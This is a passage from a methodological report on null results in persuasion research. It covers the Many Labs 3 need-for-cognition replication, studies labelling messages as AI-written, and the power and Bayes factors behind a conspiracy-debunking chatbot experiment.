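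The second null result concerns the interaction between argument quality and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Morris invited students who had scored in the upper or lower third on the need for cognition scale. Each student read strong or weak arguments for introducing the exam at their own university, then rated the quality of the arguments and how persuaded they were. Strong arguments did far better than weak ones, and the gap was wider among students with a high need for cognition, which fits the elaboration likelihood model.

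Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment as one of ten in a project that mainly tested whether results change over the academic semester. Teams at 20 universities in the United States and Canada ran the same session of about half an hour, mostly on a computer and with the tasks in random order. For the exam arguments, the researchers analysed data from 2,365 students, after removing roughly 200 who, because of a technical fault, had read about another university's exam. They measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the original 34.

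The table uses partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | 1983 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 114 | 2,365 |
| Strong against weak arguments, partial eta squared | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.67) | 0.033 (0.020 to 0.048) |
| The same difference as *d* | about 2.4 | about 0.37 |
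| Interaction with need for cognition, partial eta squared | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.29) | 0.00005 (0 to 0.002) |

The effect size *d* is twice the square root of the ratio of the explained share to the unexplained share: 2 × √(0.033 ÷ 0.967) = 0.37.

The 1983 figures imply unusually large differences between strong and weak arguments, about *d* = 3.3 among students who enjoyed thinking and about 1.5 among those who did not. At 1.5, about 93% of the people who read the strong message would rate it above the average rating of the weak one. Students who disliked thinking could therefore easily tell the two apart, and the well-known interaction was a difference between two very large effects.

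The 1983 team compared extreme groups, leaving out the middle third. This makes an interaction easier to see and could explain part of the contrast between the studies. Ebersole and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with only the upper and lower thirds and again found no interaction. By their figures, the effects in the two thirds differed by about 0.11, or about 0.30 at the edge of the confidence interval, compared with about 1.8 in 1983.

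FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome of this attempt as "mixed". That label is fair if significance is the only criterion, because the main effect was significant and the interaction was not. *An open review of Many Labs 3*, a blog post on the manuscript, proposes the stricter criterion that the new estimate should equal the old one within the error of both. By that standard the main effect did not replicate either, since the two confidence intervals are far apart.

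### One effect at twenty sites

The difference between strong and weak arguments was highly significant across all the students, but significant at only 9 of the 20 sites (45%). Someone who read the site results one by one might conclude that argument quality matters on some campuses and not on others, and look for whatever distinguishes them.

Statistical power explains the pattern without any difference between campuses. An average site contributed about 118 students, or 59 for each version, which gives a 51% chance of detecting *d* = 0.37. About ten sites should have obtained a significant result, and nine did. The number of students per site varied a good deal, which lowers the expected count slightly. Ebersole and colleagues also tested whether the effect varied between sites more than chance would produce, and found no sign that it did.

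| Comparison of strong and weak arguments | Readers of each version | Chance of detecting *d* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Nijmegen, involved students only | 15 | about 17% |
| Nijmegen, all students | 30 | about 29% |
| Average site in 2016 | 59 | about 51% |
| Study planned for 80% power | 116 | 80% |
| All sites in 2016 | about 1,180 | over 99% |

If the 20 teams had worked separately, eleven would have had a null result, despite using the same materials and probably studying the same underlying effect. Several could have offered a plausible explanation for it. A single AI persuasion study with 60 people per condition is in the same position as one of those teams.

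### Ratings of the article

The 2016 outcome was the average of five questions about the article the students had read, which the researchers treat as a rating of argument quality. Textbook summaries of the 1983 finding describe a different outcome, the students' attitude towards the exam itself. In Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, for example, students became more positive towards the exam when the arguments were strong.

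The figure of 0.37 is closer to a manipulation check than to a measure of extra persuasion. It shows that students noticed a difference between the two sets of arguments, and *An open review of Many Labs 3* counts the higher ratings for strong arguments among the signs that the project's procedures worked. O'Keefe's 2018 review found that ratings predict actual persuasion poorly, so we can't infer from 0.37 how far the strong arguments moved opinion about the exam. We also can't estimate the arguments' total persuasive effect, because there was no group that read nothing.

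The null interaction has the same limit. The 2016 project had plenty of students, so the result is strong evidence that need for cognition made little difference to how they rated the arguments under this protocol. But students who enjoy thinking might still have relied more on those judgements when deciding whether to support the exam. The Nijmegen team did measure opinions, but with too few students to test this well.

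### Possible causes of the missing interaction

Ebersole and colleagues called the failure to find the interaction one of their most surprising results, and described their finding as "an outlier in the literature, albeit a highly precise one". They considered several possible causes but found none that explained it.

The shortened scale is the most obvious possible explanation. Its reliability (how consistently the questions measure the same trait) was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the full version. Observed relationships with a trait shrink with the square root of reliability, and √(0.67 ÷ 0.87) = 0.88, so the shorter scale should have reduced the observed interaction by only about 12%, which is too little to eliminate a large one.

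There is also little evidence that inattention explains the null result. Although 37.3% of the students failed a check that asked them to ignore a question and type a sentence instead, their responses to the exam arguments did not differ reliably from those of the other students. The difference between strong and weak arguments was somewhat larger when the task came first in the session, but the interaction showed no reliable trend across task positions. If the null result arose because students had learned about the theory in their psychology course, the results should have shifted over the semester, but they did not.

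A more serious possibility is that argument quality had too small an effect overall for need for cognition to change it much. The researchers checked whether sites with a larger main effect also had a larger interaction, and found that they tended to have a smaller one (a correlation of −0.39, not significant). This check is weaker than it looks because the main effect varied between sites no more than would be expected by chance. The larger effects at some sites were therefore mostly due to chance, and should not be accompanied by larger interactions.

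A better check is to assume that both effects shrank in proportion after 1983, when the effect in the upper third was about 2.2 times the effect in the lower third. Given the much smaller average effect in 2016, the two effects would then be about 0.54 and 0.25, a gap of 0.29. The analysis of the outer thirds cannot quite rule out this gap, since its interval reaches 0.30. The analysis of all the students is a stricter test. Under the same assumption, the effect of argument quality should grow by about 0.13 for each standard deviation of need for cognition, or 0.11 after allowing for the shorter scale, but the upper confidence limit corresponds to about 0.09. The project therefore easily rules out an interaction of the original size, but it rules out a proportionally smaller one only narrowly.

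### The revised protocol

In a 2016 commentary on the replication, Petty and Cacioppo argued that its methods had predictable consequences for a study of motivation to think, and used the earlier literature to identify possible limitations. Such objections are easy to raise after a failed replication. *An open review of Many Labs 3* had warned in general that explanations based on hidden differences between studies are speculation until someone tests them.

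Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of the objections in a 2017 paper. They compared the 2016 protocol with a revised one they considered optimal, and found the interaction between need for cognition and argument quality only with the revised protocol. If that result held, the 2016 null result would be specific to the protocol used that year.

In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) then repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. They too found the interaction under the revised protocol (*p* < 0.001). Its size was *f*² = 0.025 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.056), where *f*² is the variation an effect explains divided by the variation left unexplained. This was much smaller than the estimate of Luttrell and colleagues, which fell outside the interval. The revised protocol did not work significantly better than the old one (*p* = 0.135).

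Need for cognition can make a difference with these arguments, as Petty and his colleagues held, but the difference is far smaller than the early studies suggested, as the replicators held. It is still unclear whether the difference appears because of the revised protocol. The intervals from the two large projects do not overlap, since one ends at about 0.002 and the other begins at 0.006, which suggests that something about the procedure matters. But those projects differed in more than the protocol, so the side-by-side test is the fairer comparison.

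The side-by-side test is another null result, and its power was limited. Judging by the width of the interval around 0.025, about half of the participants, some 610, followed the revised protocol. With a sample of this size, the chance of detecting a difference between the protocols was nearly 80% if the old protocol produced no interaction, but only about 28% if it produced an interaction half as large as the revised protocol's. A *p*-value of 0.135 therefore doesn't rule out a real but partial advantage for the revised protocol. Ebersole and colleagues recommended the revised protocol, with large samples, for future research on the question, which is sensible given that uncertainty.

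### The sample such an interaction needs

For 80% power, a study needs a total of roughly 7.85 ÷ *f*² participants. The 7.85 is the square of 2.80, the number of standard errors a true effect must be above zero for a study to detect it 80% of the time. For *f*² = 0.025, the total is about 315 people. With only 114 participants, the 1983 experiment had a less than even chance of detecting an interaction of this size.

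The required sample size depends on the estimated effect, which is uncertain. The same formula gives about 1,300 people at the lower end of the confidence interval (0.006) and about 140 at the upper end (0.056). A cautious team would plan for closer to 1,300. It would also discount estimates from small published studies, because journals publish significant results more readily, and a small study reaches significance only when its estimate is large.

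The figure of 315 also doesn't apply to experiments that compare AI and human labels. With two labels and two levels of quality, *f*² = 0.025 means that the quality effects under the two labels differ by about 0.63 standard deviations. In the free-bus example, the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations, and detecting it took about 1,200 people in each of four groups. A team that used 315 would have little chance of detecting a difference that small.

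### What the precise null leaves open

The two null results differ most in which effect sizes they rule out. The Nijmegen confidence interval extends about half a standard deviation to either side of the estimate, which is more than the size of the effect at issue. The 2016 interval for the interaction, which is the change in the effect of quality for each standard deviation of need for cognition, extends about 0.08 to either side. The nine-site study later estimated that change at about 0.32 under the revised protocol. When the alternative hypothesis is a spread of possible effects of that size, the 2016 data favour no interaction by a Bayes factor of about 7, compared with less than 2 for the Nijmegen result.

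However, a precise estimate does not show what caused a result. *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence* (Wegener and Fabrigar, 2018) argues that a replication contributes little to theory if its findings are open to several interpretations, especially if its measures may not work as they did in the original. The short need for cognition scale is one such measure. The same standard applies to original studies. A difference of *d* = 2.4 between two sets of arguments also needs explaining when the difference on the same topic across 20 universities is 0.37.

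The results may also depend on which students signed up. Vaughan-Johnston (2024), in *Recruitment strategies bias sampling and shape replicability*, showed North American students advertisements that mentioned cash, quick course credit, fun or an interesting topic. The advertisements appealed to people with different motives, changed who turned up, and sometimes changed whether an effect replicated. An advertisement for quick credit might therefore attract students who read the exam arguments less carefully. This is only a possibility for the 2016 project, because Vaughan-Johnston's experiments measured interest in rewards and experiences, not need for cognition, and the exam results were similar at all 20 sites.

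The null interaction is also consistent with two opposite accounts of how carefully the students read. Those with low need for cognition may have read as carefully as the others, for instance because an exam at their own university gave everyone a reason to pay attention. Or hardly anyone may have read carefully, and the strong arguments scored a little higher because their advantages were obvious at a glance. The small main effect fits the second account somewhat better, but deciding between them would require an independent measure of how much the students thought. Neither account implies that the students ignored the arguments, since both groups rated the strong ones higher. Similarly, if an AI label leaves the quality effect unchanged in an AI experiment, readers may be weighing the AI's reasons as carefully as a person's, or only glancing at both.

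## Workplace emails labelled as edited by ChatGPT

In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), Karabelnicoff and Madsen tested whether the quality effect changes when people believe that an AI helped to write a message. A note saying that ChatGPT had edited an email made the email less persuasive, but strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by a similar margin with or without the note. The researchers concluded that the label does not diminish the influence of argument quality, but their evidence is a null interaction, and the study was too small to rule out a sizeable reduction. The standard errors, intervals, power figures and equivalence tests below are approximations calculated for this report from the published coefficients and *F* values.

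### Four emails per participant

The researchers recruited 308 full-time employees of knowledge-based organisations in the UK, the United States and Canada. They removed 33 people for incomplete responses, 35 for failing attention checks and 8 for starting with a rating of complete certainty, because no evidence can change such a rating in the model they wanted to test. That left 232 people, split evenly between two groups.

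Participants read four email exchanges from a fictional marketing agency in London, in which Employee X asks for advice and Employee Y gives it. Y's argument was either strong, with statistics or other data, or weak, with only a personal opinion. Y was also either a reliable colleague (helpful and knowledgeable) or an unreliable one. For one group, every email from Y ended with "(Edited by ChatGPT)". The other group saw the emails presented as entirely human-written. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely X was to follow the advice, before and after reading each exchange, and the outcome was the change between the two ratings.

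| Effect on the change in rating | *F* | Points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong instead of weak argument | 204.95 | 18.7 | 16.1 to 21.3 |
| Reliable instead of unreliable sender | 257.13 | 20.9 | 18.4 to 23.5 |
| ChatGPT label instead of none | 13.70 | −7.2 | −10.9 to −3.4 |
| Change in the quality effect under the label | 0.46 | about −1.8 | −6.9 to 3.3 |
| Change in the quality effect with a reliable sender | 7.74 | about 7.3 | 2.2 to 12.4 |

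The label lowered the average by 7 points, so at least some participants noticed the note in the sign-off. The null interaction (*p* = 0.50) therefore can't be explained by everyone overlooking it.

### From *F* values to an interval

A standard error is needed to tell how large a change in the quality effect the study could have missed. The *F* value for the interaction, 0.46, does not provide one, but the standard error can be estimated from the other results.

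When an effect compares two conditions, *F* is the square of the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. The standard error of the quality effect across all 232 participants is therefore 18.70 ÷ √204.95 = 1.31 points. To test whether the label changed the effect, researchers have to estimate it separately in each group of 116. Halving the number of people multiplies the standard error by √2, which gives 1.85 points in each group. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √(1.85² + 1.85²) = 2.61 points, twice the original figure. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* gives the same ratio for balanced studies.

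The interaction is √0.46 × 2.61, or about 1.8 points. An *F* value doesn't show an effect's direction, but the researchers also analysed the groups separately, and argument quality had a slightly lower *F* with the label (95.9) than without it (112.2). The quality effect was therefore probably smaller with the label, at about 17.8 points compared with 19.6 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 6.9 points, which is 37% of the average quality effect, to an increase of 3.3 points.

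This calculation assumes that responses varied about equally in the two groups, and any flaws in the original analysis also affect it. If the statistical model let participants differ in their average change but not in their sensitivity to argument quality, the true interval is wider. Karabelnicoff and Madsen found that their data violated the model's normality assumption and warned that this limits the interpretation of interactions in particular. They added tests that do not assume normality, but these examine one variable at a time and so cannot check an interaction.

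The advantage of strong arguments over weak ones was about 7 points larger when the sender was reliable than when the sender was unreliable, and the researchers treated that difference as a substantive finding in favour of their model. The ChatGPT label could have reduced the advantage of strong arguments by nearly as much without the study detecting it.

The results do rule out the possibility that people stop paying attention to reasons once they see an AI label. With the label, strong arguments still added roughly 14 to 21 points. The data support well the statement in the paper's closing remarks that AI involvement "did not entirely undermine" the influence of argument quality, but they do not establish the claim in its discussion that quality had "equivalent influences" in the two groups.

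### The reductions that 232 people could detect

Karabelnicoff and Madsen planned their sample for an effect of *f* = 0.25, which is equivalent to *d* = 0.5 for two equal groups. By their power analysis, they needed 251 people for 95% power, and the final sample was slightly smaller. This shortfall matters much less than the size of the smallest change in the quality effect they would have wanted to detect.

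| Reduction in the quality effect under the label | Points | Chance of detecting it with 232 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1.9 | about 11% | about 3,500 |
| A quarter | 4.7 | about 43% | about 570 |
| A half | 9.4 | about 95% | about 140 |

The sixteenfold rule is therefore only a default. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* also covers interactions larger than half the average effect. If an effect is three times as large in one group as in the other, the interaction needs four times the sample that the main effect does. If the effect disappears in one group, the interaction needs no more people than the main effect. Testing whether an AI label stops people from reasoning takes far fewer participants than testing whether it makes them a little less careful.

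Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. In a simulation with 10% power, significant estimates were on average more than three times the true effect. If AI labels reduce the quality effect by a tenth, a series of studies of this size would produce mostly null results and a few significant ones that greatly overstate the reduction.

### Two limits and two verdicts

An equivalence test would have let the researchers check whether any change was too small to matter. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that such a test shows equivalence at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the limits for a negligible change. The 90% interval for the change in the quality effect runs from −6.1 to 2.5 points.

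Suppose a researcher regards any change smaller than 9.4 points, half the quality effect, as negligible. The estimate of −1.8 is 2.9 standard errors above the lower limit of −9.4 (*p* ≈ 0.002) and even further from the upper limit of 9.4. The test therefore succeeds, and the researcher can report that the label made no important difference.

Another researcher sets the limit at a quarter of the quality effect, or 4.7 points. The estimate is now only 1.1 standard errors above the lower limit (*p* ≈ 0.13), so the test fails. The ordinary significance test also failed, so the result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the label had an important effect.

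The stricter limit fits the claim better, because under the looser one a label that removed 45% of the influence of good arguments would count as leaving it undiminished. But both limits come from someone who had already seen the data. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) examines this problem. In the extreme case, a researcher sets the limits just outside the observed interval, here at 6.2 points. The test then always finds equivalence, whatever the true effect, so it no longer controls the risk of a false claim. A second study of the same size would produce an interval within those limits only about half the time.

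Fixing the limits in advance doesn't guarantee that they are sensible. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, that stayed within their planned limit of a 2-percentage-point difference from the standard treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration refused approval, partly because its advisers judged the limit too generous and partly because of concerns about the liver. The agency did accept an inhaled insulin as no worse than its comparator, although the company had set no limit, because diabetes research already had a standard one. Research on AI labels has no agreed limit.

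Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose reporting the smallest limit beyond which the data can exclude an effect, instead of a verdict. For the ChatGPT label, that limit is about 6.1 points, a third of the quality effect. This can reassure a reader who would worry only if the label halved the quality effect, but it does not settle the question for one who would worry about a change of a tenth. Koobs and Koning answer the objection that a limit taken from the data always passes its own test by arguing that the limit should be judged by its usefulness for decisions. Their basic guarantee holds only if researchers fix the error rate beforehand, rather than trying several and picking the most convenient limit, although the paper also develops a method that allows such a choice.

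### Pilot ratings used twice

Before the main study, 70 other people rated the materials from 0 to 100 for the sender's trustworthiness and expertise and for the quality of the argument. The researchers accepted strong versions with an average rating above 70 and weak versions with an average below 30. They used the same ratings to set the values in a mathematical model, and compared the model's predictions with the main participants' answers.

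The model comes from Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*. It uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the belief a rational person should hold after receiving evidence:

belief after = (belief before × *A*) ÷ (belief before × *A* + (1 − belief before) × *B*)

Here *A* is the probability of receiving the message if the claim is true, and *B* is the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. Both depend partly on the pilot ratings, because the model treats an average rating of 80 as an 80% chance that the argument is strong.

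A simplified example with made-up values, ignoring the sender, shows how the model turns a rating into a prediction. Suppose a strong argument has *A* = 0.9 and *B* = 0.1, while a weak one is uninformative, with both at 0.5. For an argument rated 80, *A* is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 and *B* is 0.18, so a person who starts at 50% should move to 82%. For an argument rated 20, *A* is 0.58 and *B* is 0.42, so the same person should move only to 58%. The predicted quality effect between the two ratings is therefore 24 points.

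Karabelnicoff and Madsen's predictions fitted well, with an *R*² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) of 0.865 without the label and 0.856 with it. The fit is not strictly circular, because the ratings came from different people and the model would have failed if the main participants had ignored the arguments. But the test was easy because the researchers kept only clearly strong and clearly weak versions. The model never had to predict responses to middling arguments, and any model that gives weight to good arguments and reliable senders would put the conditions in roughly the right order. *R*² from a linear regression also measures only whether predictions and answers rise together, so it would be the same if every prediction were 20 points too high.

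The main effect of argument quality is closer to circular, because one group judged which arguments were good and another group expected those arguments to work better on a colleague. O'Keefe raised the same problem with the student-exam arguments.

The null interaction does not have this problem. Both groups read the same emails, so choosing emails with a large gap in rated quality does not by itself make the gap equal with and without the label, but it may have made a difference between the groups less likely. Readers can tell data from bare opinion at a glance, so if the label made them slightly less careful, the effect might not show up with these emails but might with subtler flaws.

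The similar fit in the two groups also adds little evidence that quality kept its influence, because *R*² can stay nearly the same even when the quality effect shrinks considerably. Suppose the model predicted the four combinations of argument and sender perfectly without the label, and the label cut the quality effect by a third without changing the sender's influence. The *R*² across the four averages would fall only from 1 to about 0.96.

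### A label on human writing

People wrote every email in the study, including those labelled as edited by ChatGPT, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of believing that an AI was involved. The label was plausible, since pilot participants gave the emails an average rating of 2.55 on a scale from 1 (definitely human-written) to 5 (definitely AI-generated). But the study contains no arguments by an AI, and because the emails were labelled only as edited by ChatGPT, a reader could reasonably assume that the reasons were the colleague's own.

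*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) also kept the author constant, but the author was an AI. GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told each of 1,601 Americans that an expert AI or a human policy expert had written the message, or said nothing about its author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The gain was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval: 2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger), and almost the same as with no label.

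Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points. An equivalence test with a 3-point limit succeeds for the AI and human labels, since the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 0.5. The test fails if the analysis excludes people who did not believe the label they saw, because the interval then reaches −3.4, but excluding them can also make the groups less comparable. Both results concern the label's effect on total persuasion. The experiment could not measure an effect of argument quality, because all the messages used evidence and expert endorsement and none had a weak version. The researchers suggest that this logical, factual style may protect a message from doubts about its source.

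The drop from an AI label was about 7 points in the email study and 1 point in the policy study, but the studies differed in topic, label and question. Gallegos and colleagues asked people about their own support, whereas Karabelnicoff and Madsen asked whether a fictional employee would take advice. Participants may expect other people to distrust ChatGPT more than they do themselves. They may also expect statistics to sway a colleague but not be swayed by statistics themselves. A related problem is that rated persuasiveness can differ from actual persuasiveness. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) adds that a correlation between the two across individuals does not show that messages rank the same on both. Madsen and Wong, who used the same third-person method, acknowledged that such dialogues may not be an ideal way to vary how carefully people think.

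Two other experiments show that a label can change the gap between better and worse messages, though not always in the same direction. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, had GPT-4 write statistical and narrative arguments about health, finance and politics. A pilot had found the statistical ones stronger. The 199 British participants in the analysis predicted how a fictional character would respond. The label did not detectably change the advantage of statistical arguments for health (*p* = 0.31) or finance (*p* = 0.14), but it did for politics (*p* = 0.013). For politics, the advantage was 27 points when the label named an AI with expert training as the source, and not significant under any other label. This test was exploratory and one of three, so the finding needs replication, but it suggests that an AI label could also increase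 the quality effect.

Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found the opposite. They had GPT-4 write true and false health posts in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo, and 433 people rated the posts' credibility. A red label identifying a post as AI-generated lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones (*F* = 213.91 for the interaction). Lin and Zhang chose the posts using a credibility pretest, which built in a gap between true and false posts but does not explain why the label narrowed it. Truth differs from argument quality, and people can find a post credible without changing their opinion. Still, the result gives some reason to take the lower end of the email study's interval seriously.

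| Study | Author of the messages | What the researchers varied | What participants rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karabelnicoff and Madsen | People | ChatGPT label, argument quality, sender | Whether a colleague would follow advice |
| Gallegos and colleagues | GPT-4o | AI, human or no label | Their own support for a policy |
| Teigen and colleagues | GPT-4 | AI or human label, statistics or narrative | Whether a character would follow advice |
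| Lin and Zhang | GPT-4 | AI label or none, true or false content | How credible a post was |

None of the four compared AI-written with human-written messages under the same label. To separate the effects of real and stated authorship, researchers would have to vary the real author, the stated author and the quality of the arguments independently. They could then test whether an AI's own weak arguments do unusually well, and whether this depends on readers knowing that an AI wrote them. The second test involves a three-way interaction, whose standard error is twice that of a two-way interaction. With as many ratings as Karabelnicoff and Madsen collected, and equally variable answers, the standard error would be about 5.2 points, so the study would reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points or more.

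## A debunking chatbot told to persuade without facts

Researchers can take the arguments out and measure how much persuasion is left, instead of comparing strong arguments with weak ones. Costello, Pennycook and Rand did this in *Just the Facts* with a chatbot that tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The standard chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to avoid evidence and reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Several milder changes made no detectable difference, and those null results should be interpreted as carefully as any in the earlier cases.

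### Eight versions of one conversation

In the first of two studies, American adults recruited online described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. GPT-4 restated each person's belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept the 1,290 people who held a conspiracy belief and rated it at 50 or higher. Their average rating was 82, so ratings had plenty of room to fall. Participants then chatted with GPT-4 for three rounds and rated the same sentence again.

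The standard version had 333 people, and the seven other versions had between 127 and 164 each. In the standard version, GPT-4 had instructions to talk the person out of the theory by answering their reasons for believing it. The instructions for the fact-free version ruled out "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and other reason-based strategies, but GPT-4 still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The differences in the table are adjusted for how strongly people believed the theory at the start.

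| Version | What changed | Fall in belief | Difference from standard (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 10.9 | |
| Fact-free | No evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Informing | GPT-4 told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Short | Replies as short as possible | 13.8 | 2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Debate | Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 | 0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
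| Open | Participants told GPT-4 would try to persuade them | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |

The last two versions changed only the wording or timing of the belief question, and they did not differ detectably from the standard version either.

Study 1 had no control group, and ratings may drift down between two measurements whatever the chatbot writes. But because participants were randomly assigned, this drift would be the same on average for each version and cancel out of the 7-point gap between the standard and fact-free versions. The gap is similar to an argument-quality effect, except that the fact-free version left arguments out instead of making weak ones.

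### Bayes factors and power for the null results

Costello and colleagues report Bayes factors between 4.4 and 9.1 in favour of no difference for the four other versions in the table. These measure how strongly the data support no difference over the alternative tested. The authors also state that each comparison had 80% power only for a difference of 53 to 63% of the standard effect, so it could have missed a smaller one.

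To calculate a Bayes factor, the researchers had to specify how large a difference they would expect if one existed. They used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 points. The Bayes factor is the curve's height at zero after updating on the data, divided by its height at zero before. For the informing version it was about nine, meaning the data made a difference of zero about nine times as plausible.

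A standard deviation of 20 points is very wide when the whole standard effect is 10.9. On that curve, 59% of the differences are larger than 10.9 points in either direction (calculated here), and a loss that large would mean that the altered chatbot did not reduce belief at all. Against such a wide alternative, an estimate near zero easily counts as evidence for no difference. When the researchers doubled the standard deviation to 40, the factor for the informing version rose from 9.1 to 17.7, and when they halved it to 10, the factor fell to 4.6. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, half the standard effect, the factors for the four versions would be only about 1.3 to 2.6 (calculated here), below the 3 that researchers usually want. The evidence that the fact-free version was worse depends less on this choice, with a factor of at least 9 at every width the researchers tried.

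The second study shows that a Bayes factor can reverse when more data are added. Its own data favoured no relation between trust in AI and the chatbot's effect by about 10 to 1. But when the researchers pooled them with two earlier experiments, for a total of 2,594 people, the evidence favoured a relation by more than 30 to 1.

If telling participants about the persuasive goal had reduced the effect by 60%, the study would probably have detected it. It would have missed a 25% reduction about three times in four (calculated here). The researchers had planned for 80% power to detect a halving of the effect, but with the final groups, power was between 61% and 75%.

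To find out which losses the data exclude, a reader needs the intervals. The next table expresses losses as shares of the standard effect.

| Version | Bayes factor for no difference | Loss detectable with 80% power | Largest loss inside the 95% interval | Probability of keeping at least three quarters of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | 9.1 | 57% | 34% | 95% |
| Short | 4.4 | 63% | 19% | over 99% |
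| Debate | 8.8 | 58% | 34% | 95% |
| Open | 6.5 | 53% | 54% | 68% |

The short version has the weakest Bayes factor and the lowest power, but it provides the best evidence that nothing important was lost. Its estimate was higher than the standard version's, which is evidence against "no difference" but also against a loss. It fails a two-sided equivalence test with a limit of half the effect because it may have worked much better than the standard version. The open version's interval still includes a loss of slightly more than half the effect.

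The data support the researchers' claim that none of these features is necessary for a large effect. Individual features may still make a smaller contribution, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also chose a lenient limit, half the effect, after seeing the data.

### A third fewer claims, or almost none

The short version shows how a null result can mislead when researchers weaken the content only slightly. GPT-4.1 extracted the factual claims from each conversation, and Gemini 3 Flash sorted them by type. Specific empirical claims are concrete and checkable, such as the claim that the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge.

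| Per conversation | Standard | Short | Fact-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the chatbot | 1,226 | 588 | 829 |
| Factual claims | 26.2 | 17.7 | 7.1 |
| Specific empirical claims | 12.5 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| Fall in belief | 10.9 | 13.8 | 3.8 |

The fact-free version shows that the chatbot's facts contributed to its persuasiveness. If the researchers had run only the standard and short versions, they would have found no loss of persuasion after cutting the number of claims by a third, and might have concluded that the facts didn't matter. The fact-free version also rules out length alone as the explanation, because its conversations were longer than the short version's but much less effective.

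Low power alone could have produced the misleading null. If persuasion rose in a straight line with the number of claims, from 3.8 points at 7.1 claims to 10.9 points at 26.2, the short version would lose about 3.2 points, and the study would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting that loss (both figures calculated here). However, the interval for the short version excludes a loss of more than about 2 points, so a line that steep fits poorly. The first several good claims may produce most of the persuasion, with later ones adding little.

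The number of claims may also be a poor measure of the dose. When told to be brief, GPT-4 mostly dropped friendly and social material, and its short replies contained 3.0 claims per 100 words, compared with 2.2 in the standard version. It may also have kept its best evidence and cut the rest. Across 1,963 conversations in the two studies, each additional specific empirical claim was associated with no detectable change in persuasion (−0.003 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.09). This comparison is observational, and the chatbot may have produced more facts for people who were harder to convince. The researchers also caution that the short and fact-free versions differ in kind, so they don't bracket a minimum dose.

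Study 2 made a larger cut by comparing GPT-5.2's standard conversation with a single tailored message that contained fewer than half as many claims (18.8 against 42.6). The single message retained an estimated 79% of the effect (interval 58 to 101%). The Bayes factor favoured no difference by 2.1 to 1, although the same statistical model gave a 97% probability that the full conversation was better. With a narrower prior, whose standard deviation was half the effect, the Bayes factor would favour a difference by about 1.3 to 1 (calculated here). The single message also removed the back-and-forth, so the experiment can't show whether any loss came from this or from the reduction in claims.

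Experiments that compare strong and weak arguments, such as the Nijmegen one, usually weaken the arguments only mildly too. A null result from such an experiment doesn't show whether removing all the evidence would have had an effect.

The same reasoning applies to the null results for framing. Participants in the open version read that the AI would try to persuade them, but the instructions in both the open and debate versions still described it as "neutral and non-judgmental". In the debate version, GPT-4 had the same instructions as in the standard version, so nothing prompted it to be more combative. These were mild changes to how people saw the chatbot. A chatbot introduced as the paid advocate of a drug company, for example, might have been a good deal less persuasive.

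### Checking the messages themselves

The researchers checked that the versions differed as intended by coding the text instead of asking participants how persuasive it was. GPT-4o rated the chatbot's messages for 16 strategies, such as offering conflicting evidence or telling stories, on a scale from none to high. The researchers then reduced the ratings of each first message to five scores. The table shows how far each version differed from the standard one on these scores, in standard deviations.

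| Score | Fact-free | Informing | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | −1.90 | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| Sources and experts | −0.77 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Rapport and common ground | −0.03 | −1.42 | −1.12 |
| Stories, metaphors and examples | +1.83 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Harms and empathy | +0.58 | −0.47 | −0.35 |

This check avoids the main weakness of persuasiveness ratings, which can rise because a message has already persuaded the person rating it. GPT-4o judged what the chatbot did, not how well it worked, and had participants' replies as context but not their final belief ratings. The fact-free messages contained far less evidence, while the informing and short versions kept most of the evidence but lost much of the warmth. Neither of those two versions was detectably less persuasive, so rapport does not look essential.

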